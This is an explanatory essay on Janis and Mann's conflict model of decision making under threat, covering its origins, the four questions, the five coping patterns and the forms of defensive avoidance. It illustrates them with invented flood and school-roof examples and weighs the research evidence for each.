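# Defensive Avoidance in Janis and Mann's Conflict Model of Decision Making Under Threat

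## What is the conflict model, and what problem was it built to explain?

The conflict model of decision making is a psychological theory of how people choose when every option could mean losing something they care about. The American psychologist Irving Janis (1918–1990), best known for his studies of groupthink, and the Australian psychologist Leon Mann developed it. Their book *Decision making* (1977) is its main statement. They argued that a hard choice frightens the person making it, and that this fear can either improve or impair their thinking. They called one form of impaired thinking defensive avoidance, in which a person escapes the stress of a decision by avoiding or distorting information about it.

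Suppose a surgeon tells a man of sixty that an artery to his heart has narrowed, and recommends a bypass. The operation might kill him, but leaving the artery alone might kill him later. He wants both to accept and to refuse, and the conflict distresses him. If he believes that a better answer exists and that he has time to look for it, Janis and Mann expect the distress to motivate him to search. He asks about drugs, gets a second opinion, and listens to things he would rather not hear. If he comes to believe that he will find nothing better than the less bad of his two options, they expect him to stop looking. He cancels the follow-up appointment, tells the surgeon to do whatever she thinks best, or decides that the chest pain was mostly indigestion. If he thinks a better answer may exist but that he has no time to find it, they expect him to choose the first thing that promises relief.

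The conflict model was built to explain why people often fail to think carefully about decisions when they have a great deal at stake. According to Tait (1986), whose master's thesis, *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested the model on company executives, Janis and Mann argue in their book that important decisions produce stress, that stress limits how rationally people can decide, and that both too little and too much stress can impair how people handle information.

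### Where the model came from

Janis came to the subject through his research on war. The US Army drafted him during the Second World War and assigned him to study soldiers' morale. He later wrote *Air war and emotional stress* (Janis, 1951) for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. The book begins with how people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki reacted to the atomic bombs, then covers fear and adaptation in wartime, and ends with advice on civil defence. One of the later chapters discusses "emotional inoculation", which means giving people a mild and realistic taste of a danger beforehand so that the real thing is less likely to overwhelm them. This idea assumes that a certain amount of fear is good for people.

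He then applied the same idea to surgery patients in a 1958 book. According to de Groot's later thesis on the psychology of surgery, Janis proposed that worrying before an operation helps recovery. Patients who do this "work of worrying", as he called it, learn what pain and discomfort to expect, and so are less distressed and disappointed afterwards. Moderate anxiety was supposed to prompt this work. Patients with little anxiety would have no motive to do it, and Janis expected very anxious patients to fare badly too. The 1977 model used the same pattern for decisions, with the best results in the middle and poorer ones at both extremes.

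The curve has not held up everywhere, even in studies of recovery from surgery. Jacobsen (1983), in *Preoperative and Postoperative Psychological Factors in Recovery from Surgery*, assessed 32 men the day before a planned hernia repair and again about two days after it. He found a straight-line relation, in which men who were very anxious or depressed before the operation were still so afterwards. A study of 32 men having one routine operation cannot settle the matter, and Jacobsen measured how patients felt, not how well they decided. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the curve holds when Janis and Mann extend it from recovery to decision making.

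The model also drew on work about frightening messages and about emergencies. Janis, who taught at Yale from 1947, studied attitude change there with Carl Hovland. Part of that field concerned whether frightening messages, such as warnings about smoking, persuade people or drive them away. Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists a 1967 review by Janis of how arousing fear changes attitudes. It also lists an article he wrote with Mann on how people respond to disaster warnings, published in 1977, the same year as their book. According to Tait, the emergencies the two men drew on were severe illness, radiation poisoning, earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and air raids. In all of them, someone receives a warning and has to decide whether to go on as before.

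That research supplied a theory of fear, but Janis and Mann looked to Kurt Lewin, a founder of social psychology, for a theory of choice. Tait credits Lewin with the first analysis of decisions as psychological conflict. Lewin described how a single goal can attract and repel a person at once. Someone who wants the companionship of marriage but dreads the in-laws, for example, moves towards marriage and is pushed back by its drawbacks. Janis had already offered a "theoretical analysis" of such conflicts in *Decisional conflicts* (Janis, 1959), eighteen years before the book.

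Janis and Mann also drew on Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with what one has done. For example, someone who has just bought an expensive car notices its virtues and forgets its fuel bills. According to Tait, Janis and Mann took from the dissonance experiments the idea that people distort the facts around their decisions. They disagreed with Festinger about when this happens. Dissonance theory places it after a choice, and *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*, a recent attempt to join research on ambivalence and dissonance, still places ambivalence before the decision and dissonance after it. But Mann, Janis and Chaplin reported in 1969 that people may start talking up their preferred option before they have committed themselves to it. This matters for the theory of avoidance because rosy thinking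 before a choice can determine what is chosen, whereas afterward it may do little harm.

### Conflict, stress and "hot" thinking

Janis and Mann define decisional conflict as "simultaneous opposing tendencies within the individual" to accept and to reject a course of action, so the man with the narrowed artery can experience it without disagreeing with anyone else. According to *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model*, a 2021 study of personality and decision styles, its signs are hesitation, vacillation, feelings of uncertainty and emotional stress whenever the decision comes up. The term has since been adopted in medicine with a different meaning. According to *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, an association of nurses in North America added it to their list of diagnoses in 1988 and defined it as uncertainty about what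 to do when a choice involves risk, loss or a challenge to one's values. This is a milder idea, because a person can be unsure which of two options is better without feeling pulled both towards and away from either.

In the book, "stress" means any unpleasant emotional state that a threatening event evokes, and a hard choice counts as such an event. Tait quotes two assumptions about how much stress a decision produces.

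The first concerns goals. The more goals a person expects to go unmet, and the more important the needs behind them, the greater the stress. The heart patient wants to live, avoid pain, return to work and not burden his daughter, and his stress rises with each of these goals that his best option seems likely to sacrifice. On this account, stress depends on what he expects, so it can be far out of proportion to the real danger, as when a patient feels little stress because he wrongly thinks the operation is trivial.

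The second assumption is that when a new threat or opportunity makes someone consider a change, the stress depends on how firmly he is committed to what he is doing now. If a surgeon recommends an operation to two patients with identical arteries, the advice will be more stressful for the one who has told his family for years that he would never have surgery than for the one who never thought about it. The first patient would also have to go back on his word.

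Janis and Mann concluded from a 1969 experiment that having to make a decision is itself stressful. In the experiment, Mann, Janis and Chaplin made students choose between a foul taste and a loud noise, and monitored their heart rates throughout the session. Heart rates were highest while the students announced their decisions and fell after the debriefing, when they learned that they would have to endure neither. Tait objects that the prospect of a foul taste or a loud noise might raise anyone's pulse, even without a choice. She also describes two similar experiments, one by Fleischer with disliked foods and one by Jones and Johnson with drug doses that had unpleasant side effects, in which the researchers continuously recorded the pulse in people's fingers. In those experiments, stress began to drop before the debriefing, so relief at being let off cannot explain the whole fall. But stress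 also kept rising for a while after people had chosen, which is hard to explain if choosing causes it. A better test would compare these people with others who face the same noise or pill but have no choice.

Janis and Mann call a decision consequential if it makes the person at least somewhat anxious about failing to reach a goal or suffering losses they cannot bear. The losses may fall on the person or on a group they belong to, such as a director's company. Thinking about such decisions is "hot" cognition, the psychologist Robert Abelson's term for thinking charged with emotion. Janis and Mann put disaster victims at the most emotional end of the range and college students answering a questionnaire about an imaginary choice at the least emotional end. Executives' everyday decisions fall in between, and Janis and Mann assumed that the model applies to these too, provided the person is aware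 of "at least one mildly worrisome consequence".

That threshold is generous, and a reviewer soon questioned it. Ramon Aldag pointed out in 1980 that nearly all the well-supported cases were extreme: major surgery, draft resistance, evacuating before a flood, fleeing a fire, trying to quit smoking after a severe fright. Managers seldom feel anything like that. Aldag's doubt doesn't apply to the man with the bad artery, but it is relevant to any use of the model for people who make momentous decisions in comfortable offices, where the harm is distant and may fall on somebody else.

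### What emotion adds to theories of choice

When the book appeared, the standard account of rational choice was expected utility. The decision maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the utility U of each outcome x (how much it is worth to him) by its probability p, and adds up the results:

EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

He then takes the option with the highest total. With invented numbers for the heart patient, let full recovery be worth 100, a restricted life 70 and death 0. If the operation gives a 97% chance of recovery and a 3% chance of death, its expected utility is 97. If leaving the artery alone gives an 80% chance of a restricted life and a 20% chance of death, its expected utility is 56, so he should have the operation. The sum leaves out his sleepless nights. A theorist could add them as another outcome with its own utility, though Tait remarks that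 historically theorists had not. Even that would miss Janis and Mann's point, since in their account fear affects the inputs to the sum, through whether the man ever asks about the 3% and whether he believes it when he hears it.

There was already evidence against expected utility as a description of what people do. Tait reports a 1978 survey in which Kunreuther, Ginsberg and Miller asked homeowners in flood plains and earthquake zones how likely a loss was, how large it would be and what insurance cost. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the homeowners acted against what their own estimates implied.

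Herbert Simon had offered the best-known correction. He argued that people cannot hold all the options and consequences in their heads, so they satisfice: they set a few minimum standards, look at options one at a time, and take the first that passes. Our patient might settle on the first surgeon who has a decent record and a free slot this month. This is much more lifelike, but Simon's decision maker is only short of time and brainpower. He isn't frightened, and nothing in the theory would lead him to avoid an option because thinking about it upsets him.

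By the late 1970s a third group of theorists held that people switch between thorough and quick methods according to the task. Beach and Mitchell proposed that a person chooses a method by weighing the benefit of a correct decision against the effort of reaching it. Einhorn and Hogarth objected that weighing up methods is itself a decision, which needs a method, and so on without end. Janis and Mann explain the switching by stress, which people don't choose. In their model the person still makes judgments, such as how grave the risks are, but doesn't have to work out how much thinking the problem deserves.

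Later experiments give good evidence that conflict changes behaviour, but they leave open whether fear causes the change. In the experiments reported in *Choice under Conflict*, people became more likely to put off choosing, or to look for other options, when the experimenters enlarged or improved the set on offer. Someone who simply picks the option of highest value would never do that.

### The five coping patterns

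Janis and Mann describe five ways of handling a consequential decision, which they call coping patterns.

- Unconflicted adherence is carrying on as before without examining alternatives, because the risk of doing so seems slight.
- Unconflicted change is taking the most obvious new course without examining it, because changing seems safe.
- Defensive avoidance is escaping the stress of the decision, after losing hope of a good solution, by putting the decision off, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of the least objectionable option.
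- Hypervigilance is a frantic, poorly ordered search for a way out when time seems too short.
- Vigilance is a thorough search, an unbiased weighing of the evidence and some planning before the choice.

Janis and Mann regard the first four coping patterns as defective and expect vigilance to lead to better decisions that people are more likely to stick to. The scheme is still used in hospitals and elsewhere. *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis* (2022) applies it to parents who have learned that a fetus has a heart defect. The University of Calgary's *Coping Patterns in Decision Making*, a 2024 handout for students choosing careers, gives unconflicted adherence the motto "Till death do us part".

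The four defective patterns can be very hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Tait wanted to test all five patterns but found that the behaviour Janis and Mann associate with the defective ones is practically the same, so she instead measured how vigilant her executives had been. One heart patient may miss an appointment because he thinks his pain is trivial, and another because he has despaired of a good outcome. They differ in their beliefs about the risks, their chances of finding something better and the time they have. Janis and Mann put those beliefs into four questions.

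## What decides which of the five coping patterns a person falls into?

Janis and Mann (1977), in *Emergency Decision Making*, their article on disaster warnings, write that a warning or sign of danger raises four basic questions. The person asks, in order, whether carrying on as before is dangerous, whether changing is dangerous, whether there is hope of finding something better than either, and whether there is time to look for it. A "no" to any question settles the coping pattern, while a "yes" or "maybe" leads to the next one. Someone who never answers "no" becomes vigilant.

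The answers are beliefs, and they can be wrong. In the book's diagram of the model, which Tait reproduces, each question has a kind of evidence beside it: news of what the person will lose by carrying on, news of what they would lose by changing, signs that more information or help exists, and news of a deadline. Personality and past experience of similar decisions also affect the answers. In a later review of how the public responds to warnings, Mileti and Peek (2000) found that people's protective action depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, put three steps before any deliberation: people have to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. A family that sleeps through a siren and a family that hears it but dismisses it both stay in the house, but the first family hasn't answered any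 of the model's questions.

An invented example can show where each answer leads. It involves a flood because evacuation before a flood was among the cases for which Janis and Mann had solid evidence. A couple live beside a river with their teenage son and the wife's mother, who uses a wheelchair and sleeps with an oxygen machine. At six in the evening, the county warns that the river may come over the levee within the hour. Each version of the story differs from the last in only one of the couple's answers.

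### Carrying on as before

At first, the couple don't believe the warning applies to them. The river has risen every spring since they moved in and has never got past the garden wall, so they silence the phone and go on with supper.

This is unconflicted adherence. Nothing they value seems to be in danger, so they feel hardly any stress, and Janis and Mann think that without stress they have no motive to search. They don't ask what else they could do, or what would happen to the oxygen machine if the water got in. But they aren't avoiding bad news. If a neighbour rang to say that the levee had broken a mile upstream, they would believe him and start to worry.

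Like this couple, people often tell interviewers that flash-flood warnings come all the time and are "never about flooding where I am", according to *Why it can be hard to warn people about dangers like floods*. This belief is hard to change because it is a fair inference from experience. The same article describes a newer slogan, "Keep Your Car High and Dry", for young adults who feel invincible but would hate to see their cars damaged. The slogan makes carrying on seem riskier by pointing to a loss they already take seriously, rather than trying to frighten them about drowning.

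People who live closer to a hazard don't always see more danger. When Mount St. Helens threatened to erupt, Perry, Lindell and Green interviewed 230 people living at three distances from the volcano. According to Tait, they expected those who lived nearer to see more danger and so be less likely to carry on as usual, but people at all three distances saw about the same risk. The researchers therefore had no groups with different levels of perceived risk to compare. They still claimed support for the conflict model because everyone seemed to see a high risk and to be looking for information. Tait rightly rejects this claim. The same reasoning could also have counted it as support if everyone had seen little risk and carried on as usual.

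### Changing without a second look

Now suppose the couple believe the county. They also believe leaving is safe, since the wife's sister has a house on the hill and the road there has always been good. They put the grandmother in the car and go.

Janis and Mann call this unconflicted change. The couple have weighed the danger of staying but have not considered the journey or their destination. They feel no conflict because leaving seems to have no drawbacks.

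Janis and Mann call unconflicted change defective because of how the person decides, and they claim only that careful decisions have a better chance of turning out well. A family that leaves as soon as officials tell it to has probably done the right thing, and one that sat down to list the alternatives might drown. But a family that leaves without examining its plan may forget the spare battery for the oxygen machine, or go to a sister's house and find it locked because she is away.

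### Looking for something better

The couple hear that the bridge on the road to the hill is flooding. Staying could drown them, and now leaving could too. This is a severe decisional conflict, and how they respond depends on whether they expect to find an option better than either. They don't, because the shelters are across the bridge and they can't think of anyone who could get a wheelchair out of the house. The husband switches off the radio and says that the levee has held for forty years, and that somebody would have come for them if things were really bad.

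Janis and Mann explicitly assume that people fall into defensive avoidance when every option threatens serious losses and they give up hope of "finding a better solution than the least objectionable one." This loss of hope leads them to avoid anything that brings the threat to mind.

Hope in this sense means thinking that there might be a better option than the current one. A couple who are fairly sure of surviving on the roof may have no hope, if they are certain that no other option is better. Another couple may be in much worse danger and have plenty of hope because they think there might be a rescue truck.

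The University of Calgary's careers handout lists defensive avoiders as having little stress or anxiety, and gives them the motto "Don't disturb me now, I'll cross that bridge later." In Janis and Mann's model, defensive avoidance starts from severe conflict, but when it works it relieves the stress, at least until the next warning. To a visitor, the husband would seem about as calm as the man who thought the river would stop at the garden wall.

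### Running out of time

Somebody mentions that the fire service has a high-wheeled truck with a lift. The couple now believe there is a better way out than the bridge. But the water could arrive within the hour, nobody at the fire service answers the phone, and they don't think they can arrange anything in time. They load the car, unload it, and start carrying bedding upstairs. Then they see the neighbour's tail lights and follow him towards the bridge.

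Janis and Mann assume that when someone in severe conflict faces conspicuous signs of danger and expects to run out of time before finding an adequate escape, stress stays extremely high and hypervigilance becomes more likely. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* quotes Mann and his colleagues, who later called this state "panic-like" and described the decision maker as wavering between unpleasant alternatives. The term can mislead because police training uses it for alertness to possible danger, which is closer to what Janis and Mann called vigilance.

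Fear here impairs thinking as well as shortening the search. Janis and Mann cited experiments in which hypervigilant people made errors partly because they thought less efficiently. Easterbrook, one of their sources, concluded in 1959 that strong emotion does the most harm to tasks that need attention to many cues at once. Judging whether a car can cross a flooded bridge is such a task, because the driver has to consider the depth, the current, the car's weight and the state of the road under the water.

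Researchers have also studied deadlines with less frightening materials. Tait describes an experiment in which Christensen-Szalanski gave business students case studies to analyse. Students with five minutes were much more likely than those with forty-five to say they would have preferred different and more complex methods, and they were less confident in their answers. Wright found that people under time pressure relied more on negative information. In Bronner's simulation of company decisions, executives and students under time pressure searched for less information, and their groups performed worse. These experiments are good evidence that a short deadline reduces how much people think, which almost any theory of choice would predict. They are weak evidence about panic because the participants did not fear for their lives.

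When the threat is real, a short deadline can also be useful. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment in which people changed their behaviour more when the warning came closer to the expected weather. Adding a description of the likely damage didn't increase the response. The researchers concluded that fear of an imminent threat is an important motive. In terms of the four questions, a close deadline makes carrying on look more dangerous and leaves less time to find a way out. The researchers measured how much people responded, not how well they chose, so it is unclear who hurried sensibly and who panicked.

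Some participants in the research reported in *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* escaped conflict before choosing by shifting their view of the options' features until one option looked clearly better. Those who did this least tended to describe themselves as more hypervigilant (a correlation of −0.31 among 58 people). Perhaps they had no way of settling the conflict and so kept suffering from it, which would fit Janis and Mann's view that hypervigilant people haven't persuaded themselves of anything. But hypervigilance was the only personal trait measured that showed a reliable link, and if the researchers measured many traits, chance could have produced it.

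### Searching and weighing

Finally, if the county revises its forecast so that the water won't arrive before dawn, the couple are still worried, but they think that a good way out exists and that they have all night to arrange it. Janis and Mann assume that moderate stress leads people who expect to find a good solution to examine their options carefully and try to work one out, a pattern they call vigilance.

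Tait reduces the assumptions about hope, time and moderate stress to the familiar curve, in which people think best under moderate stress. The curve is useful for a questionnaire, but it leaves out beliefs. Stress alone can't predict whether a terrified couple will switch off the radio or drive for the bridge, because that depends on whether they hope for a better way out. The assumptions also don't cover everyone. Janis and Mann link lost hope to avoidance when the conflict is severe, and moderate stress to vigilance when the person has hope. Neither link covers someone who is only moderately worried and expects nothing better, though the diagram would classify her as a defensive avoider.

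The book sets out seven criteria for vigilance. To the best of their ability, vigilant people do the following.

1. They look for a wide range of options. The couple think of the truck, the bridge, the upstairs rooms, and a neighbour whose house stands on higher ground.
2. They consider everything they want from the decision and the values it involves. Everyone wants to live, but the grandmother also dreads being lifted by strangers.
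3. They weigh what they know about the costs, risks and benefits of each option. The upstairs rooms will stay dry, but the oxygen machine needs electricity.
4. They search hard for new information that would help them to compare the options. The wife keeps ringing the fire service until someone answers, and the son checks the river gauge.
5. They take in new information and expert advice correctly, even when it counts against their favourite option. The husband wanted to sit it out upstairs, and gives up the idea when a nurse tells him that the battery lasts four hours.
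6. They go back over the good and bad consequences of every option they know of, including those they had ruled out, before choosing. The couple look at the bridge again now that the rain has eased.
7. They plan in detail how to carry out the choice and what to do if something goes wrong. They book the truck for nine, and agree to go to the neighbour's if it hasn't come by ten.

Janis and Mann treat each of their seven criteria for vigilance as a scale that might run from zero to ten, so a person can be more or less vigilant. Four of the criteria (those on options, goals, consequences and reconsideration) overlap with what theorists of rational choice demand, but Janis and Mann set a looser standard. Tait notes that the procedure has no clear last step, because the criteria don't include a rule for choosing an option. Adding up the weighted pros and cons of each option would be consistent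 with the criteria, but Janis and Mann don't seem to require it.

The book also rates the five patterns on these criteria, with the weighing of consequences rated separately for the present course of action and for new ones. The ratings compare people with their own best performance, so a "yes" means that someone did about as well as they could.

| What the person does | Unconflicted adherence | Unconflicted change | Defensive avoidance | Hypervigilance | Vigilance |
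|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a wide range of options | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Considers all the goals at stake | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weighs the consequences of the present course | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Weighs the consequences of new courses | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Searches thoroughly for information | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Takes in new information without bias | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
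| Reconsiders the options before choosing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plans for carrying out the choice and for mishaps | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Unconflicted adherence and defensive avoidance differ in only one row, which helps explain why researchers have trouble telling the defective patterns apart. In practice, though, the couple who trusted the garden wall will believe a better forecast when they get one, while the husband who switched off the radio will find fault with it or not hear it. A new, credible warning should therefore be a rough test of which pattern a family is in.

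Gendler, Birk and colleagues (2022), in *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy*, used the criteria to score real decisions. They asked both partners in 120 couples at an Israeli hospital how they had decided whether to continue a pregnancy after a scan showed a heart defect in the fetus. The parents rated themselves from 0 to 3 on each criterion, for a maximum of 21. The 69 people who chose termination averaged 18.5, and the 171 who chose to continue averaged 10.2. Of those who chose to continue, 59% had looked for no further information about the defect and 40% had consulted nobody.

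Gendler and colleagues describe the decisions to continue as non-vigilant and ineffective, but the scores only weakly support this. The scores reflect how well parents thought they had deliberated, two to four weeks after the scan, and someone who has just decided to end a pregnancy has a strong reason to remember thinking hard about it. Secular parents were more likely than religious ones to score as vigilant. A parent whose faith rules out termination may have felt there was nothing to decide, and could therefore score close to zero without avoiding anything.

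### Why the order matters

A person who answers "no" to one of the model's questions doesn't go on to the next. A couple who don't believe in the flood won't consider how hard it would be to leave, so telling them that the shelter is warm and has a ramp should make no difference until they believe the water is coming.

Likewise, a couple without hope never get as far as considering how much time they have. If the county moves its forecast from seven in the evening to dawn, the couple who knew about the truck can stop panicking and start planning. The couple who had given up have no use for the extra ten hours, except perhaps to put the decision off for longer. They need a reason to think rescue is possible, and even that can come too late. If they hear about the truck when the water is an hour away, Janis and Mann would expect them to go from avoidance into hypervigilance, and they might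 be in more danger on the bridge than they were beside the silent radio.

These predictions assume a strict order of steps, which people may not follow. Lindell and Perry caution that few people go through every step of their own model in the exact sequence. Hope and time are also hard to separate. Tait describes hypervigilant people as beginning to lose hope of finding a solution in time. The couple might despair because they think nobody could get a wheelchair out of that house, or because they think nobody could do it by seven. If the deadline is the reason, extra time would restore their hope and help them after all. A researcher could find out which reason applies by asking what they would do with a month's notice.

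*Employing a mobile health decision aid to improve decision-making* describes a trial for patients with advanced prostate cancer that is based on Janis and Mann's model and addresses risk, hope and time together. Patients and the people who help them decide get a short tutorial on making decisions, structured discussions with their doctors, and more time to work out what they want. This is a sensible way to care for people, but testing the whole package can't show whether the hope or the time made the difference. To test what the model's order implies, researchers would have to give patients who had lost hope more time and nothing else.

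## How do procrastination, buck-passing and bolstering work?

A person who has given up on finding a good solution still has to decide, and thinking about the decision upsets them. Janis and Mann describe three ways of escaping this distress: procrastination (putting the decision off), buck-passing (shifting it to someone else) and bolstering (talking up the least objectionable option and playing down its drawbacks).

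A hypothetical head teacher can illustrate all three patterns. A surveyor tells her that the roof of the school hall is made of a type of concrete that can fail without warning. If she closes the hall, six hundred pupils will have nowhere to eat lunch or sit their exams. If she keeps it open, the roof may collapse on them. She has asked the church, the sports club and a marquee hire firm, and none can help. She no longer expects to find a better option than these two.

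### Which form to expect

Her next step depends on which escapes she thinks she has. If the letter arrives on the last day of the summer term, the hall will stand empty for six weeks. Postponing seems safe, so she puts the letter in a drawer and goes on holiday.

If the letter arrives the night before term starts, she can't tell herself that waiting is harmless, because pupils will be eating under that roof at noon. But the council employs a buildings officer, so she forwards the letter to him and feels that the matter is now his responsibility.

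Suppose he replies at once that head teachers decide which rooms to close. She has to choose before noon and expects to dislike whatever she chooses. She can still change how she feels about the choice, but nothing else, so she begins to think the hall is safer than the surveyor said.

Much of this order follows from what each form requires. People can't comfortably postpone a decision if they believe the delay will hurt someone, and they can't hand it over if nobody will take it. In *Your Biggest Barrier to Clear Thinking Under Stress*, an essay on Janis and Mann's book, the American army officer Massie (2024) writes that bolstering often happens when someone has to make "a quick, important decision without ceding responsibility to another person".

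The order is a less reliable guide to which form of avoidance people prefer. A proud head teacher with six weeks to spare and a willing buildings officer might still persuade herself that the roof is sound, and the definition of bolstering allows for that. She might also combine the forms by leaving the letter in the drawer and telling herself that the roof has survived worse winters. Massie counts stalling as a kind of bolstering, along with shutting down a team's suggestions and leaving the room to avoid bad news. That broadens the term to cover nearly all defensive avoidance. In Janis and Mann's narrower sense, people bolster by improving their opinion of an option they already favour.

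### Putting the decision off

People put things off for many reasons other than despair. *Causes of Delay in Consumer Decision Making* discusses Janis and Mann's "defensive procrastination" alongside research on students who put off writing term papers. Solomon and Rothblum traced the students' delay to fear of failure and to dislike of the task, including laziness. Lay found that pessimistic procrastinators tend to expect trouble, such as writer's block or lost notes, and can come to dislike the work as a result.

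The student and the head teacher both dread what they are putting off, but the student knows what to do and doesn't want to do it. The head teacher doesn't know what to do, because each option threatens a loss she can't accept. A tutor who sat the student down for an afternoon might get him to write the essay. Similar pressure would make the head teacher decide, but probably by making her bolster, since none of her options would be any more acceptable.

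In *Stress and the Decision Making Process*, a student essay on Janis and Mann's book, Morabito (1983) describes what they called anticipatory regret, the worry about a loss before it happens. This worry makes people hesitate, which Morabito considers good because it discourages hasty decisions. Despair also cannot explain why the people in *Choice under Conflict* postponed more when their options improved.

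Defensive delay is harmful because the judgment that waiting is safe goes out of date while nobody is checking it. Leaving the letter unopened in August harms nobody, because the hall is empty. But builders could have propped up the roof that month, and when the head teacher takes the letter out again in September, her delay has left her with the same two options and no time.

### Handing it to someone else

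Passing a decision on moves the responsibility without reducing the danger, so the harm depends a good deal on who receives the decision. Tait describes three experiments by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach that offer some evidence. They gave people business cases to solve and a choice of four methods that demanded different amounts of analysis. In two of the experiments, they varied whether the manager in the case had to answer personally for the result, whether the stakes were high or low, and whether he could reverse the decision. In the other, they put the participants themselves in that position, for example by telling half of them that they would have to defend their answers in front of their peers.

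People generally chose more analytical methods when the decision was important and irreversible and someone was accountable for it. When participants had to make the decision themselves, only accountability made a clear difference.

If that holds outside the laboratory, a head teacher who believes that the decision is no longer hers will think about it less, and a buildings officer who accepts it will think about it more. The pupils may be better off, because he knows more about concrete than she does and may have access to props that she doesn't know about. But if he assumes that she is only keeping him informed, neither of them will be thinking about the roof.

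The participants had little to fear, so the experiments can't show whether a frightening responsibility drives people to get rid of it. Tait points out a related prediction of Janis and Mann's account, that making people answer for an important decision should improve their thinking only up to a point, after which the extra stress should make it worse. In these experiments, McAllister, Mitchell and Beach found the improvement, but their set-up was unlikely to push anyone past that point.

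### Talking up the least bad option

People who bolster can distort the gains and losses, how near the consequences seem, and how much the decision seems to be their own. After the council sends the decision back to her, the head teacher might use any of these tactics.

- She exaggerates the gains. At first she wanted to keep the hall open only to avoid chaos, but now she thinks it is the best thing she could do for her pupils' exam results.
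- She minimises the losses. When she pictures the roof failing, she sees flakes of plaster on a lunch tray.
- She treats the consequences as remote. The roof will have to come down one day, probably after she has retired.
- She minimises her own responsibility. The council built the hall, and all she has done is carry on using it.

The last tactic is easy to confuse with buck-passing. A buck-passer tries to get someone else to make the decision, whereas this head teacher makes it herself and then thinks of it as someone else's.

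Morabito writes that bolsterers also look for support from peers who agree with them and avoid those who don't. They collect information that favours their choice and may misinterpret the information they receive as favouring it too. So the head teacher asks the caretaker, who has always thought surveyors worry too much, and forgets to invite the union's safety representative to the next meeting. She remembers the surveyor writing that he had seen no movement in the concrete, but forgets that he added "so far".

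Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. Massie's examples include General Sherman, who ordered a frontal assault on Confederate troops at Kennesaw Mountain during the American Civil War. The attack failed, and Sherman played down the loss of more than 3,000 men and defended the assault as a necessary test of what his army could do. A bolsterer would likewise minimise a loss and claim a new gain. But Sherman made this defence after the battle, when he had a reputation to protect, so it is weak evidence of how he reasoned before giving the order.

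Massie also gives an example from his own career. During a training exercise, he was hurrying to get target coordinates to his boss and drove straight through an area where soldiers had been firing live rifle and mortar rounds but happened to have paused. He calls this bolstering because he did what was easiest. But he doesn't describe talking himself into the route or weighing it against anything. He says he let the stress of the moment get to him and took the obvious way, which sounds more like hypervigilance.

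Bolstering is hard to measure because it makes a poor decision look well reasoned. Tait asked executives to compare a site in Michigan with one in another state on factors such as wage rates and distance to customers, and to rate how important each factor was. She treated a choice as rational if it agreed with the weighted ratings. But executives who had bolstered would pass this test easily, because they would have adjusted their ratings to suit the choice. So for 130 of the companies, Tait also compared the executives' ratings on 14 points with published figures. She admits that this is a weak check. A company that had surveyed local wages itself might have more accurate figures than the published ones, and its executives' ratings would then wrongly look biased.

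Bolstering can also be useful. Massie argues that it can settle leftover doubts and let leaders act with confidence, but that it becomes dangerous when it convinces them that their decision was the best possible, so they don't reassess it. A head teacher who has closed the hall after careful thought, and now tells herself that picnic lunches are good for children, does little harm. If she tells herself such things while she is still deciding, they may determine her choice.

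### Can bolstering start before the choice?

According to Simon (2004; not Herbert Simon), Festinger held that dissonance arises only after people have acted against their earlier beliefs and so become committed to a decision that is hard to change. In his view, they have nothing to justify before then. Simon adds that several critics, including Janis and Mann, strongly attacked the evidence for this position.

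Janis and Mann's own evidence was the 1969 experiment with the foul taste and the loud noise, in which students could bolster their preferred option before committing to it.

The experiment was meant to challenge Festinger, and it also fits the conditions for bolstering rather well. The students had two unpleasant options and little prospect of a third, and they had to make the choice themselves. However, it was only one experiment, and the ordeals were minor. It shows that bolstering can occur before commitment, but not how often this happens in important decisions.

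Later research mostly supports Janis and Mann's view that bias can begin before a choice is made. *Biased predecision processing* reviews work on the question since 1957, covering theories from dissonance to groupthink, and reports that some studies found no bias before the choice but many did. According to *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice*, once people lean towards an option, they judge new information in a way that favours it, which makes them more likely to choose it. The effect appears in risky and riskless choices, and in choices among more than two options.

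The fullest account of how valuations change comes from the experiments in *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*. Participants imagined that they were new graduates with offers from two department stores. One store, Splendor, offered a private office and a short commute, while the other, Bonnie's Best, offered better pay and more holiday. The researchers looked for "coherence shifting", which means reshaping one's valuations before choosing until they agree with an early leaning. To measure it, they asked people more than once how desirable each feature was, from −5 to +5, and how much weight each kind of feature deserved, from 0 to 8. If w is the weight and a is the rating, an offer's total is

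T = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

The researchers illustrate the process with made-up ratings from someone who leans slightly towards Splendor. Taking office, commute, salary and holiday in turn, she begins with

T(Splendor) = 4×3 + 2×(−1) + 3×(−2) + 2×(−1) = 2

and her total for Bonnie's Best is −2. Later she decides that offices and commutes matter more than she had thought and that money and holidays matter less. She also warms to the private office and minds Splendor's drawbacks less. Her new total is

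T(Splendor) = 5×4 + 3×0 + 2×(−1) + 1×0 = 18

and Bonnie's Best has sunk below −20. Neither store has changed its offer. She began with a close call and now has an easy one, and she could defend it with a column of figures.

The researchers wanted to know whether people do this to relieve discomfort. They first checked that the conflict was unpleasant by giving 247 people one of five versions of the choice. The mildest version set a 4-minute difference in commuting time against $400 a year, and the harshest set 38 minutes against $3,000. People felt more anxious, stressed and conflicted when the trade-off was larger, but the version accounted for only about 3% of the variation in these feelings. The researchers attribute the small effect to the jobs being imaginary, which is a fair explanation.

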